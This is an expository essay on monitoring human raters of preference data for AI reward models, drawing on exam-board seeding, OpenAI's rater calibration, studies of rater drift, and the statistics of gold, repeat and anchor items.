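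A buyer used to batch plans cannot translate her requirements directly into Dodge's plan. An operating characteristic curve for a batch plan gives the chance of accepting a batch at each error rate. Dodge's plan has no batches to accept or reject, so its curve gives the share of production that passes during the sampling phases. In general, no choice of i and f makes the two curves match, so statisticians instead match the plans on long-run averages, such as the share of items accepted or the error rate after inspection. The buyer can get a long-run average from Dodge's plan, but not a 5% limit on the risk of accepting a particular bad delivery.

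### How exam boards moved to seeding

The largest working example of gold items comes from school exams. When examiners mark on paper, exam boards sample their scripts once or twice during the marking period. *Description of the Marking Process Used in External Exams in General Qualifications* (2014), a report by England's exam regulator, Ofqual, gives each board's rules. At AQA, an examiner sent in at least 50 scripts about halfway through, and a team leader re-marked at least 15 of them. OCR took samples at 40% and at the end, and re-marked at least ten scripts each time. Some boards let examiners choose which scripts to send, and team leaders could see the marks they were checking.

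On-screen marking allows a different system called seeding. Before marking starts, senior examiners choose some students' answers and agree a "definitive" mark for each. The software then mixes these seeds into an examiner's work, usually about one in 20, or one in ten at the International Baccalaureate. If the examiner's mark for a seed falls outside a tolerance, such as one mark either way on an eight-mark question, the system stops her from marking that question while her team leader reviews her work and gives feedback, according to Ofqual's *Exam marking* (2018). She can carry on with other questions in the meantime. Repeated failures can lead to a permanent stop.

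In 2014, the software at three exam boards automatically suspended an examiner who failed too many seeds, while at the others it only alerted the team leader. Under WJEC's *Marking quality assurance process*, a stopped examiner discusses the problem with a senior examiner and marks further items before returning to live work.

By the time of Ofqual's *Review of Quality of Marking in Exams* (2014), examiners did two thirds of all marking on screen. In summer 2012 the share ranged from 13% at WJEC to 88% at Pearson Edexcel. Schools Week's *Inside the exams factory* reports that nine in ten examiners in a 2022 Ofqual survey marked online. In *Marking consistency metrics*, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira (2016) analyzed about 11.8 million seed items from four boards, a scale far beyond any published preference project. Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) still describes seeding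 as the method most boards use on screen, and adds that boards may correct a failing examiner's earlier marking.

Ofqual gave two reasons to think that seeding monitors examiners better. One or two isolated samples can miss a change in an examiner's severity, and a team leader who sees the first mark tends to agree with it. But scanning scripts also saves postage and prevents adding-up errors, so the boards' adoption of on-screen marking does not show that seeding improves marks. The same review found no evidence that any board's system was better in principle, and it listed the effectiveness of different quality checks as a subject for further research. *Marking consistency metrics an update* found that consistency neither improved nor deteriorated between 2013 and 2017, but on-screen marking was already common by 2013, so this result is only weak evidence about the effect of switching to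 it.

The older paper system also had an advantage that constant feedback removes. Boards usually gave examiners no feedback after the first sample, because they might later want to adjust all of an examiner's marks together. If an examiner is consistently two marks too generous, the board can subtract two from every script. But if she hears about it halfway through and becomes stricter, no single correction fits all her scripts. Feedback would cause the same problem for a statistical adjustment to the ratings of someone who favors long answers.

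Seeding works best where experts agree on the answer. Rhead and colleagues report that in 2015, about 95% of examiners' marks on physics seeds matched the definitive mark exactly. Most physics questions are short and have a mark scheme, but most preference comparisons have neither advantage.

### Close contact with raters at OpenAI

The best-known early example of calibration in preference data is OpenAI's work on summarizing Reddit posts. It followed *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), a project that relied on its vendor, Scale AI, for quality assurance. The researchers evaluated the labels afterwards and found them useful but lower in quality than their own. The raters liked some of the resulting summaries that the researchers found disappointing.

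Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, responded by keeping what they called a hands-on relationship with their raters. New raters went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Raters stayed on if they were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. During the main collection, 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare raters and show them where they disagreed. Raters could also ask questions in a chat room, attend office hours and sometimes discuss hard cases by video call. The researchers dismissed the weakest performers.

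On a subset of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (±4 points), so the two rates were about equal. The raters had therefore learned the researchers' standard about as well as anyone could. That was the aim, since the project defined a good summary by the researchers' judgment. A company that wants to know what the public prefers would need a different measure of success.

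It is hard to say how much of this came from calibration, because the project had no comparison group and also moved to large batches at the same time, retraining the model between them. Stiennon and colleagues also report that leaving out raters with lower agreement did not improve the reward model. An advocate of calibration could take this to mean that teaching raters works better than deleting their labels. It could also mean that the raters who remained after training and dismissals were too similar for leaving some out to make a difference.

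The team used a form of anchor to check for drift. Most batches included comparisons between summaries from the same two sources, an early model and the original human writers, and the team tracked how often raters preferred one source. The share stayed roughly constant, within noise. Because this was an average over all raters, it would not have revealed two people drifting in opposite directions. OpenAI kept much of the approach in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), where a second rater often gave detailed feedback on a task and the first could respond.

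### The 90% rule in Cheems

A more recent project, *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), makes correction part of the labeling work. It employed 29 full-time annotators to compare answers for a test of Chinese-language reward models. Two annotators label each prompt independently, and they must reach 90% agreement. When they differ, they discuss the case and try to settle it from the guidelines rather than from personal taste. If they can't, the case goes to the data delivery team, then the data operations team, and finally the developers. Each dispute can therefore teach the annotators something and expose a gap in the guidelines.

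Cheems then effectively adds a batch check. The delivery team verifies 30% of the labels, the operations team independently verifies another 30%, and researchers validate the result. These reviewers can see the original labels, which makes it easy to approve them without scrutiny. To counter this, the project regularly mixes cases with agreed answers into the review work, so it calibrates its reviewers as well as its annotators. A later stage can also reject labels that an earlier stage approved.

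Wen and colleagues say they had refined the process over more than six months of earlier work, but they do not test it against a simpler one. The agreement figure also has to be interpreted carefully, because people who talk until they agree are no longer giving independent opinions. Stiennon's researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with one another, compared with their usual 73%. Even with the rule, about 20% of the human judgments in Cheems conflicted with the final rankings, compared with 26–32% of judgments by the language model GPT-4o.

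### Recognized gold, easy gold and false alarms

Critics of continuous calibration can object that raters learn to spot the gold items. In the invented project, each rater sees 150 gold items in six weeks. If the pool holds only 40, a rater sees each one almost four times on average. Hettiachchi and colleagues note that workers have flagged repeated gold questions in earlier crowdsourcing projects. Feedback makes this worse, because a rater who is told he missed an item learns that it was gold. Most exam boards limited the problem in 2014 by giving feedback on seeds only to examiners who fell below the minimum standard.

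When a rater recognizes some of the gold items, the alarm takes longer to detect a drop in his accuracy. Suppose his accuracy falls to 80%, but he recognizes half of the gold items and takes enough care over them to stay at 90%. His measured accuracy falls only to 85%, and the average wait for an alarm grows from 53 items to about 120. A manager can retire gold items after using them for feedback and make new ones from recent model answers. She can also have an expert check a few of his ordinary labels, which he can't recognize in advance. If he does much better on gold items than on the ordinary ones, he has probably learned to spot the gold items.

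Easy gold items cause the same delay, because a rater who has started to favor long answers will still pass an attention test. Selecting gold items by agreement tends to produce easy ones. Toledo and colleagues took their later test questions from pairs on which at least 90% of workers had picked the same winner. Rhead and colleagues warn of an extreme case in exam marking, where seeds with perfect agreement may be blank answers.

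The manager can fix this by choosing gold items that test for the errors they are worried about, such as pairs where experts agree that the shorter answer is better. These items are harder to find, and good raters get more of them wrong. If normal accuracy on hard gold is 75%, a chart designed to detect a fall to 65% needs about 83 items, by the same approximation that gave 46 before. Using hard items is still worthwhile if easy ones would not have shown the change at all.

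The third objection is that running many tests produces many false alarms. Twenty charts with a limit of 3 produce about five false alarms over six weeks. If two raters slip in that time, most of the raters flagged will have done nothing wrong. Raising the limit to 5 cuts false alarms to about one every eight weeks, by the approximate formulas, but detecting a real slip then takes longer, about 90 items.

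A manager can do better by keeping the sensitive limit and having an expert check 50 of a rater's recent labels after each alarm. The manager then retrains or pauses the rater only if at least eight of those labels are wrong. This second test clears 88% of raters who are still at 90% accuracy and confirms the drop for 81% of those who have fallen to 80%. On average, the manager would retrain or pause fewer than one rater by mistake in six weeks. Raters have to be allowed to keep working during the check, or each false alarm will still cost someone a day's pay.

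## How much raters drift, and how fast

If raters' judgment didn't change over time, a manager would only need to test them once. In the invented project, she might give each applicant 100 gold items and reject anyone who missed 15 or more. She would then accept 93% of raters who are 90% accurate and reject 92% of those who are 80% accurate. Checking a sample from each batch would be enough to catch faults in the software or the guidelines, and she would learn little from weekly gold items.

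If raters change, their test results go out of date, and which later check can help depends on how fast they change. If a rater gets worse on a Monday and stays worse, the batch check comes after he has finished all 500 of the week's labels. A CUSUM chart of his gold items takes about two weeks to signal a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%, so it helps only with changes that last longer than that. A rater who has one bad afternoon and recovers overnight will have answered two or three gold items in that time, and neither check is likely to catch him.

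### Four patterns of change

Researchers use the word "drift" for different things. Quellmalz (1980), in *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process*, kept it for a rater's progressive departure from agreed criteria within one scoring session, and called differences between sessions "scale instability". Park (2011), in *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*, a dissertation on exam marking, instead studied changes from one test administration to the next. For quality control it helps to separate four patterns:

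- Gradual change in one rater: he favors longer answers a little more each week.
- Sudden change in one rater: he misreads a revised guideline on Wednesday and applies the wrong rule from then on.
- Random inconsistency: he sometimes picks a different answer when he sees the same close comparison again, with no trend over time.
- Change shared by all raters: everyone gets used to polished answers and starts to mark down plain ones.

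Random inconsistency is not drift, but a manager can easily take it for drift.

| Pattern | Expert sample from each batch | Gold items | Repeat items | Anchor items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual change in one rater | Seldom visible unless someone adds up his results | Visible over weeks | Visible if the two showings are weeks apart | Visible with enough anchors per rater |
| Sudden change in one rater | Visible only if large | Visible, sooner if large | Visible if it falls between the two showings | Visible with enough anchors per rater |
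| Random inconsistency | Looks like ordinary error | Looks like ordinary error | Visible | Visible only if the same rater repeats them |
| Change shared by all raters | Visible unless the experts changed too | Visible if the items test for it | Visible if the two showings are weeks apart | Visible |

The table omits agreement between raters because raters who all drift in the same direction keep agreeing. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that shared drift also does the most damage to a reward model, since averaging over many labels weakens independent shifts but not shared ones.

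### Examiners over days, months and years

Most long-run measurements of rater drift come from exam marking, where a large recent study found little change. Palermo, Bunch and Ridge (2019), in *Scoring Stability in a Large‐Scale Assessment Program*, followed a testing program shared by several US states through three consecutive administrations, from 2016 to 2018. They measured rater severity with "validity responses", student answers that experts had already scored, the equivalent of gold items. Mathematics marking stayed relatively stable. Raters became slightly stricter on short English answers and on some essay traits, but moderately more lenient on other essay traits.

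Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) reports that cumulative drift moved a student's scaled score by less than one point on scales 432 to 582 points wide, or under a quarter of one percent of the range. The study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, but the company marks tests commercially and employed the researchers, so it had an interest in the result.

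Individual raters can be much less steady than this. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) covers the writing paper of a national exam in English as a foreign language from 2002 to 2014. It used one measure of severity and two of consistency, and found that individual raters' characteristics were not stable. It was difficult, though not impossible, to predict how a rater would mark in one administration from how they had marked in the previous one. The group became steadier when fewer newcomers replaced existing members.

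The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Palermo and colleagues estimated the net effect on scores, which can stay near zero while some raters grow stricter and others more lenient. A company that pools all its labels into one reward model cares mostly about the net effect. But these changes offset each other only if the raters label the same kind of material. If the two raters who label coding prompts both grow stricter, leniency among eighteen others who label recipes and essays won't correct the coding labels.

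The finding about newcomers probably matters more for preference work than for exams, because vendors hire and lose raters during a contract. If a vendor replaces half its raters between weeks three and four, the labels may shift even though no individual rater has changed. A buyer who looked only at batch averages would mistake this for rater drift and might order retraining for raters whose judgments hadn't changed.

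Severity can also change within days or weeks, according to three older studies that Park summarizes. Congdon and McQueen (2000) followed trained raters on a large assessment for seven rating days and found that severity differed from day to day. Lunz and Stahl (1990) looked at three grading periods for essays and oral exams and found significant instability in two of them. Myford (1991) examined ratings of dramatic performances over a month and found significant changes among raters at every level of expertise. "Significant" means only that chance is an unlikely explanation. When raters mark thousands of scripts, even a difference too small to affect anyone's grade can be significant, so these studies don't establish that the changes were large.

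These results may also carry over poorly to preference data because exam researchers mainly measure severity, most of which cancels in a comparison. A rater who becomes harsher and takes one point off both answers still picks the same winner. Severity does matter for projects such as HelpSteer2, where raters score single answers. Park lists a related rater effect, a tendency to avoid the ends of a scale. A preference rater who develops it will stop choosing "much better", which changes the recorded strength of preferences but not the winners.

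What doesn't cancel is a change in discrimination, the ability to tell better work from worse. It can be added to the Bradley-Terry formula as a multiplier a:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a · (r(A) − r(B))))

If *a* falls from 1 to 0.5, a rater picks the better of two answers whose scores differ by 2 73% of the time, down from 88%. His labels now carry less information, although he has no new bias.

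Park examined raters' scoring month by month on a teacher certification test and a high school writing test, both of which used the same raters for long periods, and his statistical models detected changes in their behavior. He then simulated drift to see how often a model would still put essays in the right score category. Changes in discrimination affected this more than changes in severity, which had only a minimal effect. A likely explanation is that the model can estimate how strict each rater is and adjust for it, but no model can recover distinctions that a rater has stopped making.

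This is mildly good news for anyone who relies on gold items, because a fall in discrimination directly produces more wrong answers. It also means that a buyer of preference labels can't take reassurance from the small severity effects in exam marking, because they don't show whether raters still discriminate well or have started to prefer different qualities.

### Crowd workers who barely changed

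The best evidence for stable raters comes from crowdsourcing. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) expected workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to tire of repetitive tasks or learn to do the minimum. They analyzed about nine million image annotations collected over three to nine months. Some workers described parts of an image, some wrote questions and answers about it, and others verified the answers. The analysis followed workers who had completed at least 100 tasks, which took roughly five to seven hours.

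| Task | Workers followed | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end | Average change in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image descriptions | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% | 3.3 points |
| Questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% | 3.1 points |
| Verification | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% | 3.1 points |

The last column matters most because the averages at the start and end could match even if individual workers had changed a lot. Some of those three points must be noise, because the researchers estimated each worker's accuracy from a limited number of tasks. For the question and verification tasks, a ten-point change, the size of the slip in the CUSUM example, would be about two standard deviations above the average change. A manager watching twenty such workers might wait a long time to see a change that large.

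Among workers who wrote questions and completed at least 200 tasks, average accuracy on the first five tasks also predicted accuracy on the last tenth of their work. The average error was 3.4 points, compared with 6.9 points from guessing the overall average for everyone. Hata and colleagues conclude that a requester who has identified good workers can use fewer gold items, which is similar to the argument for screening raters once and then checking batches.

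An experiment with 1,134 workers tested whether people adjust their effort to the standard demanded. Some had to keep their accuracy on attention checks at 96% or higher, and others at 70% or higher. Within each group, half could see their current score. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four conditions, and neither the threshold nor seeing the score affected it significantly. The threshold did affect who kept working. Of the 267 workers who faced the high threshold and could see their scores, 200 stopped once they fell below it.

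Stricter acceptance rules did not improve anyone's work, so a buyer who rejects more batches may only drive weaker raters away. Showing workers a running score did not improve their work either, but a score is less helpful than an explanation of each mistake, the kind of feedback OpenAI's raters received.

The study is limited evidence about preferences for several reasons. The tasks had answers that most people would accept, such as whether the zebras in a picture have stripes. All the workers already had approval ratings of at least 95%, so the worst had probably been filtered out. Those who struggled could leave, and fewer than one in four of the people who described images completed 100 tasks. The workers who stayed produced 94.5% of the descriptions, though, so this attrition matters less to a buyer than it might seem. Workers could also stop whenever they felt tired, which raters on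 scheduled shifts often can't do.

The researchers judged accuracy against the majority of other workers, so they could have missed a change shared by everyone. But six months after the original collection, they sent each of 15,000 descriptions and answers to three new workers, and the new majority matched the old one 99.3% of the time. The shared standard for facts about pictures had therefore stayed the same. No comparable check exists for the public's taste in chatbot answers, which could well change over six months as people use chatbots more.

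Workers can also put in less effort while staying accurate. About 7% of those who described images, and 2% of those who wrote questions, drifted toward generic sentences that fit almost any picture and could still be factually correct. A preference rater might similarly give one stock reason for every choice, which gold items would not reveal. Speed is a poor warning sign, since workers on the verification task became about 25% faster with practice, from 4.5 seconds per item to under 3.4, and were no less accurate.

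Long-run averages may also hide changes that happen within a day. Ferrara, Alipourfard and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamics of content quality in collaborative knowledge production*, studied millions of answers posted online between 2008 and 2014. Within a single session, each successive answer was shorter and less likely to be accepted, while over the long term people's answers improved. Writing answers is harder than comparing them, so raters may tire less. Still, a similar pattern in rating would leave the weekly averages steady and make the last hour's labels worse than the first hour's. Shorter sessions would fix that better than a chart or a batch check.

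### Preferences judged twice

There is much less direct evidence from preference labeling, and most of it concerns consistency over a few days. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbots to use remembered information about them, asked 87 participants to compare answers to their own questions. Ten of them returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons with their earlier choices hidden. They chose the same answer in 51 of the 75 (68.0%). They did so in 34 of the 46 comparisons where they had first rated that answer "much better" (74%), and in 17 of the 29 where they had rated it "slightly better" (59%).

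The sample is small, so the margin of error on the 68% is about 11 points either way. The gap between strong and slight preferences is expected but could be due to chance. Because of that gap, the researchers tested their models only on "much better" comparisons. The other 32% of cases were not necessarily reversals, since switching to "about the same" also counted as a failure to repeat. The participants were also untrained and reporting their own taste, which may be less repeatable than a trained rater's application of guidelines.

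Raters seem to repeat their judgments more consistently when the question is narrower. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had annotators rate how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then showed them some pairs again after a substantial delay with the order reversed. They gave exactly the same rating for overall similarity in 16 of 24 cases, for similarity of form in 18, and for similarity of meaning in 19. The average change was a third of a point or less.

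Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for pairs of similar prompts scored by the same person. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart, and found such pairs throughout the typical annotator's work, not just that of a few bad annotators. Some of those differences may be reasonable, because the prompts were similar but not identical. The comparison also leaves out when the person gave each score, so it cannot show drift.

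*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) includes a careful recent measurement of drift in text annotation. The paper studied how often "rather than" annoys readers of research papers. Two of its authors each labeled 1,000 uses as annoying, legitimate or unsure, in two batches on different days, without knowing which papers were recent. In each batch, 40 early items appeared again later under new identifiers. Across both batches, the first annotator gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeated items (76%) and the second to 67 (84%). Most items were legitimate, so labels would often have matched by chance, but few repeated items moved into or out of the "annoying" category.

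The second annotator was mostly consistent on repeated items, but found 5.6% of the uses from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, with no trend within either batch. The repeats could not have revealed this change because each item and its repeat were in the same batch. The increase may be partly due to chance. A test for a trend across the annotator's whole labeling order gave a p-value of 0.07, so a trend at least that strong would appear about 7% of the time if there were no real trend.

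The first annotator, by contrast, felt increasingly annoyed by the phrase as the work went on, yet labeled almost the same share of 2026 uses annoying in both batches, 11.5% and 11.6%. In a further set of papers labeled later, the first annotator's rate rose to 17.9%, while the second annotator's was 5.0%. Raters' own impressions are evidently a poor guide to whether they have drifted. Results from two annotators who knew the study's aims can't establish a general rate of drift, but they show how repeated items within each batch can miss a change between batches.

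The main evidence on whether preference raters drift together is still from Stiennon and colleagues, who placed anchor comparisons in most of their batches and found no clear shift in how raters judged them. Those raters received regular feedback, so the result describes raters under calibration. Searches have found no larger study that follows preference raters over weeks or months, though laboratories and vendors may well hold such data privately.

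### Telling drift from inconsistency

A repeat rate of 68% sounds like a sign that people change their minds, but a rater who never changes could produce it. Suppose she always leans toward the same answer in each pair, and on any given day picks that answer with a probability of 80%. She makes the same choice twice if she follows her leaning both times or goes against it both times:

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

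So, excluding ties, she repeats 68% of her choices, whether she sees the comparison again a month later or just an hour later, provided she has forgotten the first showing. Averaging several labels would compensate for her inconsistency, and she doesn't need retraining to correct drift because her standard hasn't changed.

Drift would lower the repeat rate as the interval between ratings grows, but the drop can be small. Suppose a rater's leaning switches from the shorter answer to the longer in a fifth of all comparisons. Her repeat rate would drop only from 68% to about 61%. A researcher would need about 690 repeats at a short interval and another 690 at a long one to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

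Checking the direction of her changes takes far fewer repeats. If she is only inconsistent, she will switch from the shorter answer to the longer about as often as the reverse. After the drift just described, about 65% of her switches will be toward the longer answer, and 210 repeats that span the change are enough to detect the imbalance with the same probability. At 25 repeats a week, one rater would need more than eight weeks to provide them, which is longer than the whole invented project, but all twenty raters together would need only half a week. A short project can therefore reveal shared drift quickly, but a moderate drift in any one rater will be hard to prove.

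This comparison depends on naming the suspected direction in advance. Obvious candidates are length, formatting, flattery and the answer's position on the screen. A rater whose preference flips toward the longer answer in some pairs and toward the shorter in others would show no imbalance.

### What a drift study would have to record

A preference pipeline could run such a study with little new machinery if it kept the necessary records, which many projects may not do. Each label would need a lasting rater identifier, the time, the position in the session, the guideline version, and the order in which the two answers appeared. The study would also have to log the dates of feedback, retraining and pauses to distinguish spontaneous changes from successful corrections. It would also need to record which model wrote each answer and the kind of prompt, because a changing mix of items can look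 like a change in raters.

The repeated comparisons should come at several intervals, from later the same day to several weeks, and some must cross from one batch to another, as the case of Zamaraeva and colleagues' second annotator shows. Swapping the two answers in a random half of the repeats would distinguish a habit of picking the left-hand answer from a stable preference. Close comparisons should be reported separately, because raters will repeat an easy choice almost every time, and pooled results would hide a change in the hard ones.

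To detect a change shared by everyone, the study also needs a fixed set of anchors and some raters who have not worked on the project. If the regular raters' judgments of the anchors change between weeks one and six, but newcomers judge the anchors as the regulars first did, the work itself has probably changed the regulars. If the newcomers' judgments also differ from the regulars' first ones, the cause may be a change in the instructions or in public taste. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* describes a related design in a statewide exam, where raters rescored first-year papers so that analysts could adjust for differences in marking between the years.

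The records have to include raters who quit or are dropped, at least up to the day they leave. Otherwise the study will follow only the steadiest raters and underestimate drift. Finally, a few randomly chosen raters would have to work without feedback for the whole contract. Their labels would show how far raters drift when nobody corrects them, but the project would have to check those labels more thoroughly or leave them out of training.

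## What raters can be measured against

An inspector needs to know the right label to call another one wrong, and a manager needs to know which way a rater has strayed to correct him. For many comparisons, nobody knows which label is right. *How Humans Help LLMs* reprints one such comparison from the original HelpSteer data, in which the prompt asks for the history of the bed. Both answers go from simple platforms through medieval canopies to adjustable beds, and a careful rater could prefer either.

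A project can compare a rater's label with an expert's label, the majority label from other raters, the rater's own earlier label for the same comparison, or a written rubric. Each catches some faults and misses others.

| Reference | What a mismatch may mean | What a match can hide |
|---|---|---|
| An expert's label | Carelessness, or a taste that differs from the expert's | A bias the rater shares with the expert |
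| The majority of other raters | Carelessness, or a minority opinion | A bias most raters share |
| The rater's own earlier label | Carelessness, a close call or a change of mind | A fixed habit, such as choosing the longer answer |
| A written rubric | A rule the rater ignored or misread, or an unclear rule | Faults in the rubric itself |

### Experts and majorities

Raters can be measured against an expert's label, but experts often disagree with one another. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) recount that OpenAI's researchers agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest pairs, which compared a model's summary with a human-written one, and about 65% of the time on the hardest, which compared two summaries from the same model. Random choices would agree 50% of the time.

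Suppose the researchers all leaned the same way on each hard pair, and equally strongly. Agreement of 65% would then mean that each picked the favored summary only 77% of the time. A rater who always picked it would seem wrong on 23% of the hard pairs when checked against a single researcher. A pipeline that compares two answers from its latest model produces many hard pairs.

A majority vote is steadier than one person's judgment. In the same data, agreement rose from 72% between individual annotators to 77% when the project used the most common choice among three. But a majority can be narrow. Gooding and Mansoor show one comparison on which 22 annotators split 11 to 11, and another on which all 22 chose the same summary. A rater who disagrees with the unanimous choice has probably made a mistake. On the tied comparison, one more vote would create a majority, and half of the original annotators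 would then count as wrong.

Managers can avoid this problem by testing raters only on clear cases. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* argues that gold items need nearly certain answers and the same format as ordinary work. It proposes using a trained reward model to select the comparisons on which the model is most confident, which human experts can then filter. On most of the six preference datasets, the response the model preferred matched the human label in more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons where it was most confident.

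The researchers also tried such items on 90 online annotators, alongside items with instructions to select a particular option. With both kinds, people who got every test item right did better on the remaining comparisons than people who missed any. The gap was wider with the realistic items, which are harder to recognize as tests. But if the reward model has learned to favor long answers, its most confident choices will favor them too, and raters who don't will be marked wrong on the gold items.

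Disputed comparisons can be useful for training even if they are poor for testing raters. Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each. The four training sets were the comparisons with the highest rater agreement, those with the lowest, a set covering a range of agreement levels, and a random sample. The model trained on the range was the most accurate on new comparisons, and the one trained on the lowest agreement was clearly the worst. The study used a single dataset of summaries, so the order of the top three could easily change on other data. Still, the results suggest that a project should not delete every comparison on which its raters disagree.

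### Written rubrics

A rubric replaces the question "which answer is better?" with rules that raters can apply regardless of personal taste. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, tested how much difference such rules make. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and asked them all to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

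| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply the definition with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Giving people a short definition made no real difference. They disagreed about much the same posts as people who gave their personal views. A preference project that only tells its raters to choose the "more helpful" answer is therefore probably collecting personal opinions, even if its managers intend otherwise.

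Agreement of 93.7% shows that people applied the guidelines consistently, but not that the guidelines were right. That level of agreement may also be hard to reach in preference work, where the guidelines have to cover recipes, medical questions and code as well as short posts. Röttger and colleagues concede that even long guidelines leave gaps, which people fill with their own judgment.

With a rubric, a manager can trace a disagreement to its cause. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a project in which judges graded mathematical proofs written by language models, a coordinator reviewed disagreements to see whether they came from a misunderstanding, an ambiguous instruction or an error that a judge had overlooked. When one judge had many discrepancies, the coordinator went through the instructions with that judge. This procedure suits proofs because whether a proof has a logical gap doesn't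 depend on the judge's preferences. If judges were comparing two competent essays, the coordinator would often need a fourth category for disagreements in which both judges understood the instructions but had different tastes.

### How many checks an expert needs

*How Humans Help LLMs* turns the choice of reference into a calculation. It assumes that a rater pays attention to a share η (eta) of comparisons and tosses a coin on the rest. When he pays attention, he chooses the first answer with probability p, the share of people who would prefer it. An expert chooses it with probability p_e. The rater then matches the expert with probability

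P(match with expert) = (1 + c̄ · η) / 2

where c̄ is the average of 4 · (p − ½) · (p_e − ½) over all comparisons. This number measures how clear the comparisons are to both people. If the rater and the expert would each choose the first answer 90% of the time, c is 0.64 and an attentive rater matches the expert 82% of the time. If each would choose it 60% of the time, c is only 0.04 and he matches 52% of the time. Checking such a close comparison reveals almost nothing, because a coin would match 50% of the time.

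For repeat items, the corresponding formula is

P(match with own earlier label) = (1 + (1 − δ) · η) / 2

where δ (delta) allows for careful people who don't always repeat themselves. A fully attentive rater gives the same label again with probability 1 − δ/2.

Before testing any particular method, the researchers worked out how well an ideal inspector could do, one who knew the true p of every comparison. She wants to tell a fully attentive rater from one whose attention has fallen to some lower level. Her chance of failing the first and her chance of passing the second cannot add up to less than

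½ · e^(−n · D)

where n is the number of labels she inspects and D measures how much evidence one label provides on average. On three of the four datasets they examined, she needed between 100 and 500 labels to bring this sum down to a reasonable level. On the fourth, where most comparisons had a clear winner, she needed far fewer.

The researchers assume that a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, and conclude that checking a few hundred of them for every rater is infeasible. A company that could afford that many expert checks could have the experts do the labeling instead, but would then need someone to assess the experts. The exact range is somewhat uncertain because only one of the four datasets bases its preference probabilities on human scores, while the others use scores from GPT-4 or reward models. If those scores favor one response more strongly than human scores would, the true numbers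 are higher.

### Attention of 100% against 80%

Suppose a manager in the invented project wants to distinguish a rater who attends to every comparison from one who attends to 80%, with a 5% risk of error each way. If the match rates are p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number of checks is

n ≈ ( 1.645 · (√(p₁(1 − p₁)) + √(p₂(1 − p₂))) / (p₁ − p₂) )²

where 1.645 is the normal-distribution value for a 5% risk. The table assumes that a careful rater matches the expert 75% of the time, repeats his own label 90% of the time and matches gold answers 95% of the time.

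| Reference | Match rate at 100% attention | Match rate at 80% attention | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's label on an ordinary comparison | 75% | 70% | about 860 |
| Rater's own earlier label | 90% | 82% | about 200 |
| Near-certain gold answer | 95% | 86% | about 110 |

The first row requires so many checks because guessing is hard to detect against a noisy standard. The less attentive rater guesses on 100 of his 500 comparisons, but half of those guesses match the expert, and careful work would have matched only three quarters. Guessing therefore lowers his overall agreement by only five percentage points. The lower bound would allow a total risk of 10% after far fewer checks, about 250, so the published range of 100 to 500 should not be read as a working sample size.

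The rater makes only 500 comparisons a week, fewer than the 860 needed, so no single weekly expert check can settle the question. Even if an expert checked all 500, the manager would still have about a 10% risk of error each way, because the uncertainty comes from the rater's coin tosses and the expert's own variability, not just from sampling. She therefore has to pool evidence across weeks or raters. A batch inspector who reads ten labels per rater each week would need 86 weeks to reach 860 for one rater. Checking 43 labels from each of the twenty raters would produce 860 in one week, but would show only whether the group's average attention had fallen. Pooling one rater's results over many weeks also assumes that he stays the same, and the manager is trying to find out whether he does.

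A rater who guesses on everything is much easier to catch, because his match rate with the expert falls from 75% to 50%. About 38 checks are enough to detect the guessing.

Repeated items do better than expert checks whenever a careful rater agrees with himself more often than with the expert. The manager could collect 200 repeats in one week, but they would take up 40% of the rater's time. At 25 a week, collecting them would take eight weeks, which is longer than the project lasts.

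The advantage of repeats over expert checks depends heavily on how consistently careful raters repeat their own labels. *How Humans Help LLMs* assumes they do so reliably, and some of its simulations use a rate of 99%. If the true rate were 68%, as among the returning participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the manager would need about 1,900 repeats, more than twice the number of expert checks. But the formula applies the attention rate only once to each pair of labels. If the rater's attention can lapse separately at each showing, his repeat rate falls from 90% to about 76%, and 70 repeats are enough. A manager should therefore measure the repeat rate of raters she trusts before relying on these numbers.

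### Consistent for the wrong reason

The model assumes that an inattentive rater guesses at random, but people who want to save effort often follow a simple rule instead. A rater who always chooses the longer answer passes every repeat check, while a careful rater passes only 90% of them. If the first rater repeated all 200 of his labels, the formula would put his attention at 125%. This impossible result is a useful warning, because a careful rater would almost never repeat all 200 labels. The manager should then check whether length alone predicts the rater's choices.

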